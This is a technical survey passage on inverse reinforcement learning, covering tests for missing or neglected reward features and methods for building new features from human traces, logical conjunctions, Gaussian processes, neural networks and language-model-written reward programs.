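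*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) offers a more formal check. Its algorithm sorts rewards into those compatible with the demonstrations with high probability, those incompatible with high probability, and those it cannot yet classify. The user needs more data when most candidate rewards are unclassified, but more data will not help if every reward that the features can express is incompatible.

It is hard to tell whether a demonstrator was careless or the feature set is missing a feature. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) showed that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and how that person turns rewards into behaviour. A test for missing features therefore needs an assumption about the demonstrator, and its result is only as reliable as that assumption.

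### Low apparent rationality

Bobu and colleagues assume that demonstrators follow the Boltzmann model and are reasonably competent. A person's behaviour should then look nearly optimal under some choice of weights if the features cover what the person cares about, and close to random under every choice if they don't. The test therefore estimates the weights θ and the rationality parameter β together. It fixes the length of θ at 1 because scaling θ up would have the same effect as raising β.

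In the main example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The reward has three features: how efficient the motion is, how far the cup is from the table, and how close the cup is to a laptop. A person guides the arm through the task, and the program then takes these steps.

1. List the candidate weight vectors. Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1 before scaling to length 1, which gives 19 different vectors.
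2. List nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.
3. Generate 1,500 other trajectories by optimising random rewards built from the same features.
4. For each of the 171 pairs of θ and β, calculate the probability of the demonstration, exp(βθ·f)/Σ exp(βθ·f′). Here f is the demonstration's summed features, with signs chosen so that higher is better, and the sum runs over the generated trajectories. Multiply by the prior to get the posterior.
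5. Raise a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every weight vector.

At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely, whatever the weights. So if a demonstration is no better than a typical alternative under any weights, a β near zero fits it best, and the posterior spreads almost evenly over the weight vectors.

Bobu and colleagues first generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table. The posterior peaked at the correct weights and the highest β. A person's demonstration with the same aim also gave the correct weights, but a somewhat lower β. They then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a distance the features did not include. The posterior spread over all 19 weight vectors at the lowest values of β.

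The last demonstration was optimal, so its low β could only come from the missing feature. A user with real data cannot be sure of that, because someone who moved the arm at random would produce the same posterior. The grid of weights can also cause a false alarm because it contains no negative weights. A person who wanted the cup near the laptop might trigger the flag even though the reward has a laptop feature.

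#### Demonstrations from 12 people

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm from the shelf to the table, past a laptop. The accompanying table shows the result for each of four aims.

| Aim of the demonstrators | Is the feature in the list? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the correct weights in 10 of 12 | Correct weights, β about 1 |
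| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low β for all weights | Still more probability on the lowest β |
| Keep away from the person's body, new starting position | No | High β on the laptop feature for some, low β for others | Fairly low β, slightly higher for the laptop feature |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | No clear peak | Correct weights, fairly high β |

The third row contains missed detections. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the laptop feature explained them well. The same error can occur with the courier's log. If the log contains only choices between A and B, a learner whose only feature is speed estimates β at 1.386. With the courier's true weights it would get 1.07, so the missing feature makes the courier look more reliable.

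The fourth row shows the opposite error. The table feature adds up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the optimal motion lowers the cup to the table immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. The feature was in the list, but its formula did not match what people meant by "close to the table".

The first row shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. One good demonstration gave a β of about 100, but the 12 together gave about 1, because two of them came too close to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating ε on a few simulated trajectories, but a threshold based only on perfect ones could be too high for a group that includes two careless people.

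They consider the test's most serious limitation to be that a rich enough feature set can keep β high even when a feature is missing. If the courier's learner had a separate feature for every street, some set of weights would fit almost any short log, and β would be high. Detecting a missing feature would then take many demonstrations, varied enough that no single set of weights could fit them all. The test is therefore best suited to short feature lists like the one in the experiment. Low β may also mean that the Boltzmann model is wrong, and the test cannot distinguish this from a missing feature.

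#### Corrections during a task

Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for people who push the arm while it is moving. It assumes that a person first decides how the features should change and then chooses a push that achieves this with little effort. Let u be the actual push and u\* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

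where k is the number of joints and λ sets the cost of effort.

Suppose the only feature is height above the table, k is 7 and λ is 1. A push of size 3.1 with a downward component of 3 wastes 3.1² − 3² = 0.61 of effort and gives a β of 5.7. A push of size 5 with the same downward component wastes 5² − 3² = 16 and gives a β of 0.22. In the second case, the person was probably trying to change something other than height, such as the angle of the cup.

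To decide which values of β count as low, the researchers collected pushes from another 12 people, telling each person which feature to correct. Estimated β was significantly higher when that feature was in the list (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a learner with a fixed β would have drawn false conclusions from those pushes.

The final study, again with 12 people, compared a fixed β with an estimated one. With an estimated β, the learner changed its weights less when a push was probably about something outside the list. Participants corrected either the cup's height or its angle, each with and without the relevant feature in the list. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the final motion significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and participants reported fewer unwanted changes (p = 0.0046). When the feature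 was present, the two methods did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that ignoring poorly explained pushes prevents harm. It is weaker evidence that the test detects missing features, because Bobu and colleagues do not report how often it missed an absent feature or raised a false alarm. They also calibrated it on the same kind of robot and task they evaluated it on. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) goes further by learning a new feature when β is below the threshold.

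#### Features that fail in a new setting

A low β can also appear when the robot has the right feature but learned it from only one arrangement of objects. If someone moves the laptop, the feature may still penalise the space where the laptop used to be. If the robot treated this as a missing feature, it would add a second laptop feature, and another each time the laptop moved.

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a check for whether a feature is missing or only needs updating. When a push near the moved laptop gives a low β, the program shifts both the planned path and the corrected path back to the laptop's old position and estimates β again for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, that feature belongs to the moved object and only needs updating. If none does, the program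 infers that a feature is missing.

In the simulated example, both features were zero along both paths at the new position. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The program correctly linked the laptop feature to the moved object. The only evidence is this one scene with two objects. The method also assumes that each push concerns one feature, and the user must tune the threshold.

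### The smallest change that makes the actions look optimal

When a fit is poor, Benac and colleagues instead assume the experts acted nearly optimally and ask how much information the records must lack for this to be true. In their blood-pressure example, a quarter of patients receive treatment A and the rest treatment B, for a reason the records omit. Benac and colleagues let the reward differ between patients and search for the smallest differences that make all the decisions look right.

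#### Why the size needs a fixed scale

The size of these differences is meaningful only once the scale is fixed. Suppose the reward contains a term wz, where z is the hidden information for one patient and w is a weight the learner can choose. Multiplying w by 1,000 and dividing z by 1,000 leaves the reward unchanged, so z can be arbitrarily small.

Benac and colleagues remove this freedom by adding the hidden part directly to the reward, without an adjustable weight:

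r(x, a) = r₀(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₖₐ.

Here r₀ is the reward that all trajectories share, x is the recorded state and a is the action. Each kernel κ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at its centre μₖ and decreases with distance. The coefficient zₖₐ therefore measures how much the reward for action a changes near that centre, for one trajectory. The size of the perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Each coefficient counts once per trajectory, even if it affects many decisions. The recorded variables are normalised so that a variable with large units does not dominate the distances.

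The noise in the policy, which Benac and colleagues call the temperature, also has to be fixed, because the size of the required reward change depends on it. In the blood-pressure example with one decision per patient, suppose every patient's actual treatment should have a probability of 95%. At their temperature of 0.3, the shared reward favours B by 0.33. The reward then has to change by 1.21 for a patient who received A and by 0.55 for one who received B, which averages 0.72 over all patients. At a temperature of 1, the average for the same decisions would be 2.39.

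#### The two phases

The method first fits the shared reward with every perturbation set to zero, as a standard method would. It then freezes this reward and fits the perturbations, with a penalty on their size. A second penalty keeps the values of actions without a perturbation close to their first-phase values. Without these restrictions, the method could improve the fit by changing the shared model, and the perturbations would no longer measure what the shared reward fails to explain in the records.

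This order can also hide missing variables, because the first phase attributes to the recorded variables everything they can explain, including the effects of missing variables that move with them. The learner with only speed fits the choices between A and B perfectly, so it would match the courier's 80% without further perturbation.

#### Results in three settings

The navigation tests used 500 simulated trajectories each. An agent moves up to a central area and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden yes-or-no variable. A harder version has two such turns, controlled either by the same hidden variable or by a separate one for each turn. The learner sees only the agent's position. The cancer and intensive-care tests use real or simulated treatment records, from which Benac and colleagues removed different sets of variables.

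| Setting | Accuracy without perturbations | Accuracy with perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, least informative variable removed | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
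| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

For navigation, the accuracies cover only the areas where the agent has to turn. Elsewhere, the standard method was already almost perfect.

The two-turn tests give the best reason to use this method, because it detected a difference that accuracy did not. The standard method's accuracy was nearly the same with one hidden variable as with two, but the perturbation was more than twice as large with two. The perturbations also fell into two groups with one hidden variable and four with two, matching the number of hidden situations.

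The method can also show where information is missing. In the cancer test with only the time recorded, the standard method did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations appeared near those months. In intensive care, adding variables with little predictive value hardly changed the size of the perturbations, which suggests that their size reflects information relevant to decisions and not just the number of variables.

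The accuracies with perturbations are less impressive than they look, because the program must fit each trajectory's perturbation to that trajectory's own actions. In the intensive care data, 30 kernels and four possible actions gave each patient 120 coefficients, for an average of about 60 recorded steps. The size penalty constrains these coefficients, but some of the improvement still comes simply from having more of them.

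A single perturbation size is also hard to interpret. The 5.63 for intensive care might reflect unrecorded bedside observations, or disagreement and error among doctors. Benac and colleagues attribute it to missing information because they assume the experts are competent. The number of coefficients needed to explain the decisions could help to test this assumption. A steady hidden factor, such as a patient's allergy, changes many decisions in the same direction, so a few coefficients can account for it, whereas erratic choices in nearly identical recorded states would need many or remain unexplained. A user could also simulate experts who see only the recorded variables and make occasional mistakes, then measure the perturbation their behaviour requires. A much larger value in the real data would be better evidence of missing information.

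The method needs kernels that are well spread over the recorded states. Benac and colleagues expect this coverage to become difficult to achieve when there are many variables.

### Features that vary too much between demonstrations

A feature in the list can still receive the wrong weight if the demonstrator neglected it. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the distance from the laptop vary. The fitted reward then gives that distance almost no weight. Neither of the other tests is likely to detect the error, since a reward with this low weight explains the demonstrations well.

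Merker and colleagues use a variance test to look for under-demonstrated features, treating a wide spread in a feature's values across demonstrations as a sign of neglect. They assume that the feature list already contains every relevant feature, so the test cannot detect a missing one.

#### Calibrating the variance

A spread of 10 centimetres may be large for one feature and normal for another, so Merker and colleagues use simulations to estimate what spread to expect for each feature. For every subset of the features, they generate demonstrations from a simulated person who controls the features in that subset and ignores the rest. They repeatedly draw ten of each subset's demonstrations and calculate every feature's variance. This gives two reference distributions of the variance for each feature, one for when the person controls it and one for when they do not.

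For real demonstrations, the program multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances under each possible set of neglected features, combines the result with a prior, and picks the most probable set. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, which is one reason to remove distractors first with a language model.

Suppose the variance of the laptop distance is typically 0.01 when a person controls it and 0.05 when they do not. If the variance of ten samples follows the usual chi-squared distribution, an observed variance of 0.02 is about equally likely in both cases, but a variance of 0.03 is 35 times as likely when the person does not control the distance. A small change in the sample can therefore change the conclusion, and more demonstrations would make it more stable.

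The simulated reference also helps with features that can hardly vary in the environment. If the laptop is in a corner that no path approaches, the distance to it will vary little whether or not the person cares about it. The two reference distributions will then overlap, and the result will correctly be inconclusive.

#### Simulated and human demonstrators

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee across a table. The four relevant features were the distances from a laptop, the table and a person, and how upright the cup was. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five that focused on the features the program queried. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

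Asking about the features that varied most gave better rewards than asking about random ones in all four single-feature cases and all six pairs. The results approached those of a program that knew which features the demonstrator had neglected. Neglecting the table distance did little harm even at the start, because trajectories that were good on the other three features often also kept the cup low. High variance therefore does not always mean a bad reward.

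These conditions favoured the test because the simulated demonstrator followed the same model that produced the reference distributions and completely ignored the neglected features. A person is more likely to pay some attention to each of these features, which would put the variance somewhere between the two references.

Merker and colleagues' study with 12 people tested only what happens after detection, since the researchers supplied the name of the neglected feature. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot either named the feature, showed the motion it had learned, or gave no guidance. Naming the feature raised the learned reward by 0.021, while showing the motion lowered it by 0.016, about as much as giving no guidance did.

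Most of this gain came from how the program used the new demonstrations. When the robot named a feature, the program assumed that the new demonstrations gave information mainly about that feature and the old ones mainly about the others. The same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017 without this assumption, and the differences between the three conditions were no longer significant when the program made it. In practice, though, the assumption is justified only if the program has told the person what to focus on.

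Naming a feature did not reduce participants' reported workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's motion and two preferred no guidance.

A program using the variance test could mistake disagreement between people for neglect if a user pooled their demonstrations. When the robot named the distance from the person, the standard deviation of that distance between participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Some participants interpreted the request as keeping a safe working distance, and others as staying as far away as possible. They were all paying attention, but they disagreed about what the robot should do. This result does not contradict the test's main assumption, because the test compares demonstrations from one person.

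### Choosing a test

The table shows the likely result of each test when there are enough demonstrations.

| Cause of the problem | Estimated β | Smallest perturbation | Variance of listed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature, unrelated to the listed ones | Low | Large | Does not identify the missing feature |
| Missing feature, closely correlated with a listed one | Can be high | Small | Does not identify the missing feature |
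| Demonstrator careless about everything | Low | Large | High for all features |
| Demonstrator neglected one listed feature | Can be high | Small | High for that feature |

A user should first check whether there is enough data, since every test is unreliable with a small sample. A user can fit the reward to half of the demonstrations and then to all of them. If the weights or β change substantially, collecting more demonstrations is a better next step than searching for a missing feature.

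The next step is to estimate β, which requires little beyond the original fit when the feature list is short. Separate estimates for different kinds of situation are useful because a single β for the courier's whole log would hide the difference between the 80% and the 35%. The user should set the threshold using demonstrations, some of them poor, from people of ordinary skill.

If β is low but the user has good reason to trust the demonstrators, the smallest perturbation can show where the records lack information. If the demonstrators' skill is in doubt, the user can ask them to repeat the same task under the same conditions. Careless demonstrators will tend to act differently each time, while those with a stable preference that the features omit will tend to act the same way. This test fails if an omitted factor, such as the weather, changes between repetitions.

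Even if β is high, the user should check the variance of any feature with a weight near zero before removing it. Asking the demonstrator whether the feature matters takes less effort than collecting new demonstrations, and Merker and colleagues suggest adding this question to their method.

All of these checks can fail to detect a missing feature that is closely correlated with a listed one. To find it, the user needs situations in which the two features differ. For a courier who has only chosen between A and B, ten choices between C and D would probably be enough. The learner whose only feature is speed predicts that the courier will take C eight times, but the courier would take it only three or four times.

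## Adding the missing features

A user who can name the missing quantity and write a formula for it can add it to the feature list. Often users can name the quantity but can't write the formula. For example, someone may know that a robot should keep a cup away from a laptop without knowing how the danger decreases with distance. Haug and colleagues' teacher chose from a list of ready-made features, whereas the methods below build new ones. These methods differ in how much a person has to supply, but all of them need inputs that contain the missing information, so none can build a smoothness feature for the courier if no sensor or map records how smooth a street is.

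### Features taught by a person

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022), a person teaches a robot arm one feature at a time. The person gives a "feature trace" by moving the arm from a state where the feature's value is high to one where it is low, without letting the value rise along the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, they hold the gripper above the laptop and move it away, then repeat from other heights and in other directions.

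A neural network φ then learns a value for each state. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ on the same trace, the probability that s has the higher value is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training raises this probability for every such pair. Traces in the tests average 31 states, and a trace of that length contains 465 pairs, so a few traces provide many training examples. A second loss pushes the same probability towards one half for any two starting states and any two end states, so that all traces begin at one value and finish at another. The program then normalises the feature so that its weight is comparable with those of other features, and fits linear reward weights to demonstrations or corrections in the usual way.

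People find it easier to order states than to give them numbers, but an order doesn't fully determine the feature's shape. Squaring a positive feature, for example, preserves the order of its values but changes which rewards are linear in it. The shape therefore also depends on the training losses and the network. In tests on a real robot arm with six known features, the learned shapes mostly resembled the true ones. Four traces were enough for height above the table and closeness to the laptop, but a feature that discouraged passing between two objects needed more traces.

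Twelve people with technical backgrounds also used a mouse to teach three features in a simulator. Their features were much more accurate than untrained networks and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), although a study this small could miss a moderate difference. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so they did not test whether people can recognise for themselves what the robot lacks.

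The designer also had to choose the network's inputs. The full state included joint and object positions and the gripper's orientation. Training on all of it worked badly because of chance correlations between positions and orientation, so Bobu and colleagues used only positions for some features and only orientation for others. The method therefore still required someone to know which part of the state each feature depended on.

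### Logical combinations of components

Sometimes every relevant quantity is in the feature list, but the reward depends on a combination of them. Suppose a different courier likes speed on smooth streets and dislikes it on rough ones. Route A is fast and smooth, B is slow and rough, C is fast and rough, and D is slow and smooth. Their rewards are 1.386 for A, −1.386 for C and zero for B and D. No weights on speed and smoothness can produce these rewards, because under any linear reward in those two features, A and B have the same total as C and D. Adding the feature "fast and rough", which is 1 only for C, makes it possible, with weights of 1.386 on speed, 0 on smoothness and −2.773 on the new feature.

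In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) build such conjunctions from a long list of yes-or-no components. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the method starts with no features and then alternates between two steps.

1. Find a reward over all states that makes the demonstrated actions optimal, staying as close as possible to what the current features can express.
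2. Fit a small regression tree to this reward. The tree divides the states by one component at a time, so each of its branches ends in a conjunction such as "fast and not smooth". These conjunctions become the new features.

Levine and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, where the expert drove fast but not in the right lane. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning, and a boosted version of maximum margin planning that adds decision trees as features.

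| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Constructed conjunctions | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosted margin planning, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosted margin planning | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |

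The error rate understates how differently the methods drive. Margin planning's error rate was only about four percentage points higher than the conjunction method's, but it drove at less than half the expert's speed. Average speed can also mislead, since the boosted version that started from a speed feature matched the expert's average exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane. Levine and colleagues explain that boosting cannot discard irrelevant features and chooses its trees by comparing only the demonstrated path with the current best path, while their own method considers every state.

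The first step makes every demonstrated action optimal, including the expert's mistakes, and with enough components, some conjunction will always explain a mistake. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid fitting mistakes this way by using the Boltzmann model and a prior that favours few conjunctions. The prior is an Indian buffet process, a distribution over tables of zeros and ones in which each row stands for a component and each column for a conjunction. The number of columns is not fixed, so the data can determine how many conjunctions there are. Their sampling algorithm repeats the following steps.

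1. Switch single components on or off for the whole reward.
2. Change which components appear in each conjunction, and which of those it negates.
3. Propose entirely new conjunctions.
4. Change each weight slightly.

At each step, the sampler is more likely to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable. The final reward is an average over the samples.

Choi and Kim tested their method on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 near colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere. Their method found four conjunctions, and the 2010 method found 21. The two weights largest in magnitude, −11.53 and 8.61, belonged to the two correct conjunctions. The other two conjunctions included colour 3, a distractor, and one of them had a weight of −7.29. A short list lets a reader see such an error, though it does not guarantee a correct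 reward.

They also predicted the routes of San Francisco taxis, using 500 trips over a network of 20,531 road segments. The components included road type, speed limit, number of lanes and the angle of each turn.

| Method | Turns predicted | Distance on the correct roads |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy, components only | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights set by counting how often drivers used each component | 83.8% | 43.4% |
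| Bayesian, components only | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian, with conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Adding the conjunctions improved the Bayesian method by less than two percentage points on either measure. Simple counting also beat the maximum entropy method, so the choice of fitting procedure mattered at least as much here as the richer features. The learned reward is still easy to check. It penalises hard left turns most, and it also penalises turns on a highway, except soft rights such as those onto an exit ramp.

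Both methods require an expert to supply every component that might matter. Baimukashev and colleagues avoid this step by generating polynomial candidate features from the state variables, but the state variables must then contain the relevant information.

### Gaussian-process rewards

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the explicit list of conjunctions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here it expresses the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. A function called a kernel defines "similar":

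k(x, x′) = v·exp(−½ Σ wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²),

where x and x′ are the feature vectors of two states, v sets the overall variance of the reward, and wₖ is the relevance weight of feature k.

If both relevance weights are 1, the rewards of routes A and C, which differ by one unit of smoothness, have a correlation of exp(−½) = 0.61. The correlation between A and B, which differ on both features, is 0.37. If street-name length has a relevance weight of zero, two routes that differ only in that feature must have the same reward.

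The method learns the relevance weights together with the reward.

1. Choose a set of reference points in feature space, namely all the states in the demonstrations and some random others.
2. Guess the reward at each reference point, and guess v and the relevance weights.
3. Use the kernel to interpolate the reward to every other state.
4. Solve the decision process for this reward and calculate the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model.
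5. Add the log-probability of the guesses under the Gaussian process, which is higher for smoother rewards. Change the guesses in the direction that raises the total, and repeat from step 3.

The method thus largely infers feature scale from the data. Multiplying smoothness by 10 and dividing its relevance weight by 100 leaves the kernel above unchanged. The method still depends somewhat on units, because Levine and colleagues add a penalty of Σ log(wₖ + 1) to push the weights of irrelevant features towards zero, and assume a small, fixed amount of noise in the position of each reference point. The effects of both change with the units. The method is also sensitive to mixing the features, because each feature has its own relevance weight and the kernel contains no cross terms.

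Their main test used a grid of coloured objects, like Choi and Kim's. With 12 colours, the grid had 24 distance features, only two of which affected the reward. Given 16 or more short demonstrations in a world with two colours, the learned reward produced policies about as good as those from the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, performance remained good as they added distractor colours. An L1-type penalty improved the linear maximum entropy method, but no linear combination of the features could express the reward.

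Highway tests show that a good fit in the training environment is weak evidence that a method has found the right features. With binary features, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods on the road where the demonstrations took place, but much better on new roads, because the earlier methods had expressed a reasonable reward through the wrong features.

Levine and colleagues chose problems that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect the ordinary maximum entropy method to do about as well when good linear features are available. Their method can settle on a poor local optimum, so they restarted it several times. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of reference points. In Choi and Kim's comparison, the Gaussian process matched explicit conjunctions when the expert was optimal and did slightly better on the highway task. It did worse when the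 expert acted at random 20% of the time.

### Neural rewards

A neural reward replaces θ·φ(s) with a network that learns its own features from the raw state, so the designer doesn't have to list the features or choose a kernel. The designer still chooses the network's inputs, number of layers and training demonstrations, and each choice can exclude the true reward or favour a wrong one. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, for example, nearly always failed when its reward network could not observe the food.

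Bobu and colleagues compared taught features with a network trained on demonstrations by the maximum entropy method. In the first test, the true reward gave equal weight to one known and one missing feature. One learner received a correction and up to ten feature traces for the missing feature. The network received up to ten demonstrations, each about twice as long as a trace, and also had the known features. The reward with the taught feature was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Its error fell as the number of traces grew, while the network's error did not show this trend with more demonstrations. Taught features still did better when novices taught them in the simulator and the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

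When both learners started with no features, the results were less one-sided. The network received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations for rewards that depended on one, two or three features. The learner that was taught features received at most that many traces, plus one to three demonstrations. The network did worse on the three-feature reward, even with 30 demonstrations. With enough data, it learned the single-feature reward, height above the table, about as well as the other learner. When novices taught the features, the two methods did not differ significantly, possibly because small errors in several features added up.

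The learners in these tests receive unequal information. A feature trace identifies the quantity that matters, while the network has to learn it from whole trajectories. The tests are stronger evidence for asking people about features than against neural rewards in general, since 30 demonstrations are few for a network.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) report results for larger data sets. They trained agents by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator network supplies the reward. The table shows average scores on simulated walking robots.

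| Robot | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,212 |
| Walker | 790 | 1,982 | 2,675 |
| Ant | 3,871 | 5,521 | 6,239 |
| Humanoid | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,455 |

Ten demonstrations were nearly enough for Hopper but far too few for Walker, so the number a neural reward needs varies by task. Distractors can matter more than the number of demonstrations. In a simulated room, GAIL agents trained on 2,000 demonstrations per task always reached a red ball when it was the only object, but succeeded only 35% of the time when there were others. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded every time in both cases.

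### Features written by language models

A language model can suggest features that no demonstration identifies, because its training text describes what people usually care about. However, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) reports that prompting a model for features or a whole reward function tended to produce many irrelevant features.

Sapora and colleagues use demonstrations to correct the model's suggestions. Their method, GRACE, writes the reward as a short program.

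1. A language model reads some of the expert's trajectories and writes several programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. A score measures how well each program separates the expert's states from those of an untrained agent.
3. The language model receives a high-scoring program, together with states that the program misjudged, and writes a revision. The best programs survive, and the cycle repeats.
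4. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program's reward. Its trajectories become new counterexamples, which can expose rewards that an agent can exploit.

With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs led to success in every attempt at reaching the red ball among distractors and at opening two doors. GAIL, with 2,000 trajectories, succeeded 35% and 37% of the time, respectively. The comparison overstates the reduction in data because GAIL's reward model took images as input, whereas the programs took a grid of codes for object type and colour, which already divided the scene into useful components.

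The programs also failed in some cases. In all the room tasks, they perfectly separated expert states from the others on held-out data. But on a new task, opening a matching door, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the learned reward and 79% with the true one. A reward can distinguish success from failure but give an agent too little guidance on how to succeed, a problem Sapora and colleagues found in early programs for the two-door task. For the humanoid robot, programs written by GPT-4o scored 5,809, below GAIL's 6,521 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model cannot reason well over long lists of numbers.

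*Residual Reward Models* (2025) shows what can happen without such revision. A language model wrote a reward for a simulated walker, and the researchers deliberately left it unchanged to test it as a starting point for learning. The reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though neither is a mistake in the task. While the walker was barely moving, the only useful signal came from the posture terms, which favoured standing still. The learned part of the reward first had to cancel this error.

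People can also correct the features directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which responds to remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o first checks whether the current features cover the remark and, if not, writes code for a new one. It then looks for the broader intention behind the remark and may extend the laptop feature to all electronics. Finally, it removes features that now seem irrelevant. FLEX learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

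The researchers compared FLEX with three simpler uses of the same language model on a 9-by-9 grid. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| Method | Missing feature | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only add features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Start with every feature and remove some | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
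| Ask once for a complete new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

FLEX's lead in these scenarios is unsurprising, because they were designed around its three operations. A test with five successive corrections to a simulated robot arm is more informative, because the objects changed between corrections. FLEX reached a high score after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they picked up spurious features. The pattern was similar when typed corrections from 12 people were combined with an expert's demonstrations on a real arm.

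Like the filter Merker and colleagues used, FLEX relies on what most people want, so someone who worries only about their laptop might get a robot that avoids every phone and calculator too. FLEX also learns nothing about weights from a remark like "Stay even further away from the laptop".

Other recent methods begin after this stage. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses what to ask a person about neglected features. It assumes that a designer, a learning algorithm or a language model has already produced a list of candidates.

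### Expressiveness and identifiability

The courier who likes speed only on smooth streets illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of a larger span. Suppose that in the log, the courier chooses A over B 80% of the time and C over D 20% of the time.

A learner whose only features are speed and smoothness fits both figures exactly, with a weight of 0 on speed and 1.386 on smoothness. It therefore predicts an even split between A and D, which are equally smooth, but the courier would take A, the faster route, 80% of the time.

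Adding the feature "fast and rough" brings the true reward into the span, but every reward with weights (t, 1.386 − t, −2t), for any number t, fits the log exactly. The true reward has t = 1.386, the earlier wrong reward has t = 0, and the shortest weight vector has t = 0.231. The predicted chance of choosing A over D is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which can take any value between 0% and 100%.

| Features | Choices in the log | Rewards that fit exactly | Predicted chance of A over D |
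|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and smoothness | A or B, C or D | One | 50% |
| The same, plus "fast and rough" | A or B, C or D | Infinitely many | 56% with the shortest weights |
| Speed and smoothness | A or B, C or D, A or D | None | 63% at the best fit |
| The same, plus "fast and rough" | A or B, C or D, A or D | One | 80% |

The third row assumes equal numbers of each choice. The learner needs both the new feature and the extra choices to recover the reward. Adding the feature improves the prediction only from 50% to 56% if the log stays the same. The extra choices show that no weights on the original features fit well.

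A user can check for this before fitting by building a matrix with one row for each kind of choice in the log, where the row lists how much the options differ on each feature. If the rank of the matrix is lower than the number of features, some combination of weights has no effect on the observed choices. Here the rows for the first two kinds of choice are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1), so the rank is 2, one less than the number of weights. Choices between A and D add the row (1, 0, 0) and raise the rank to 3.

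The documentation of econirl, a software package for estimating rewards, recommends such a check. In one of its grid-world examples, the choices could not identify two of the three directions in the reward. The documentation warns that gradient ascent can drift along these directions. In one of three runs, the resulting policy collapsed.

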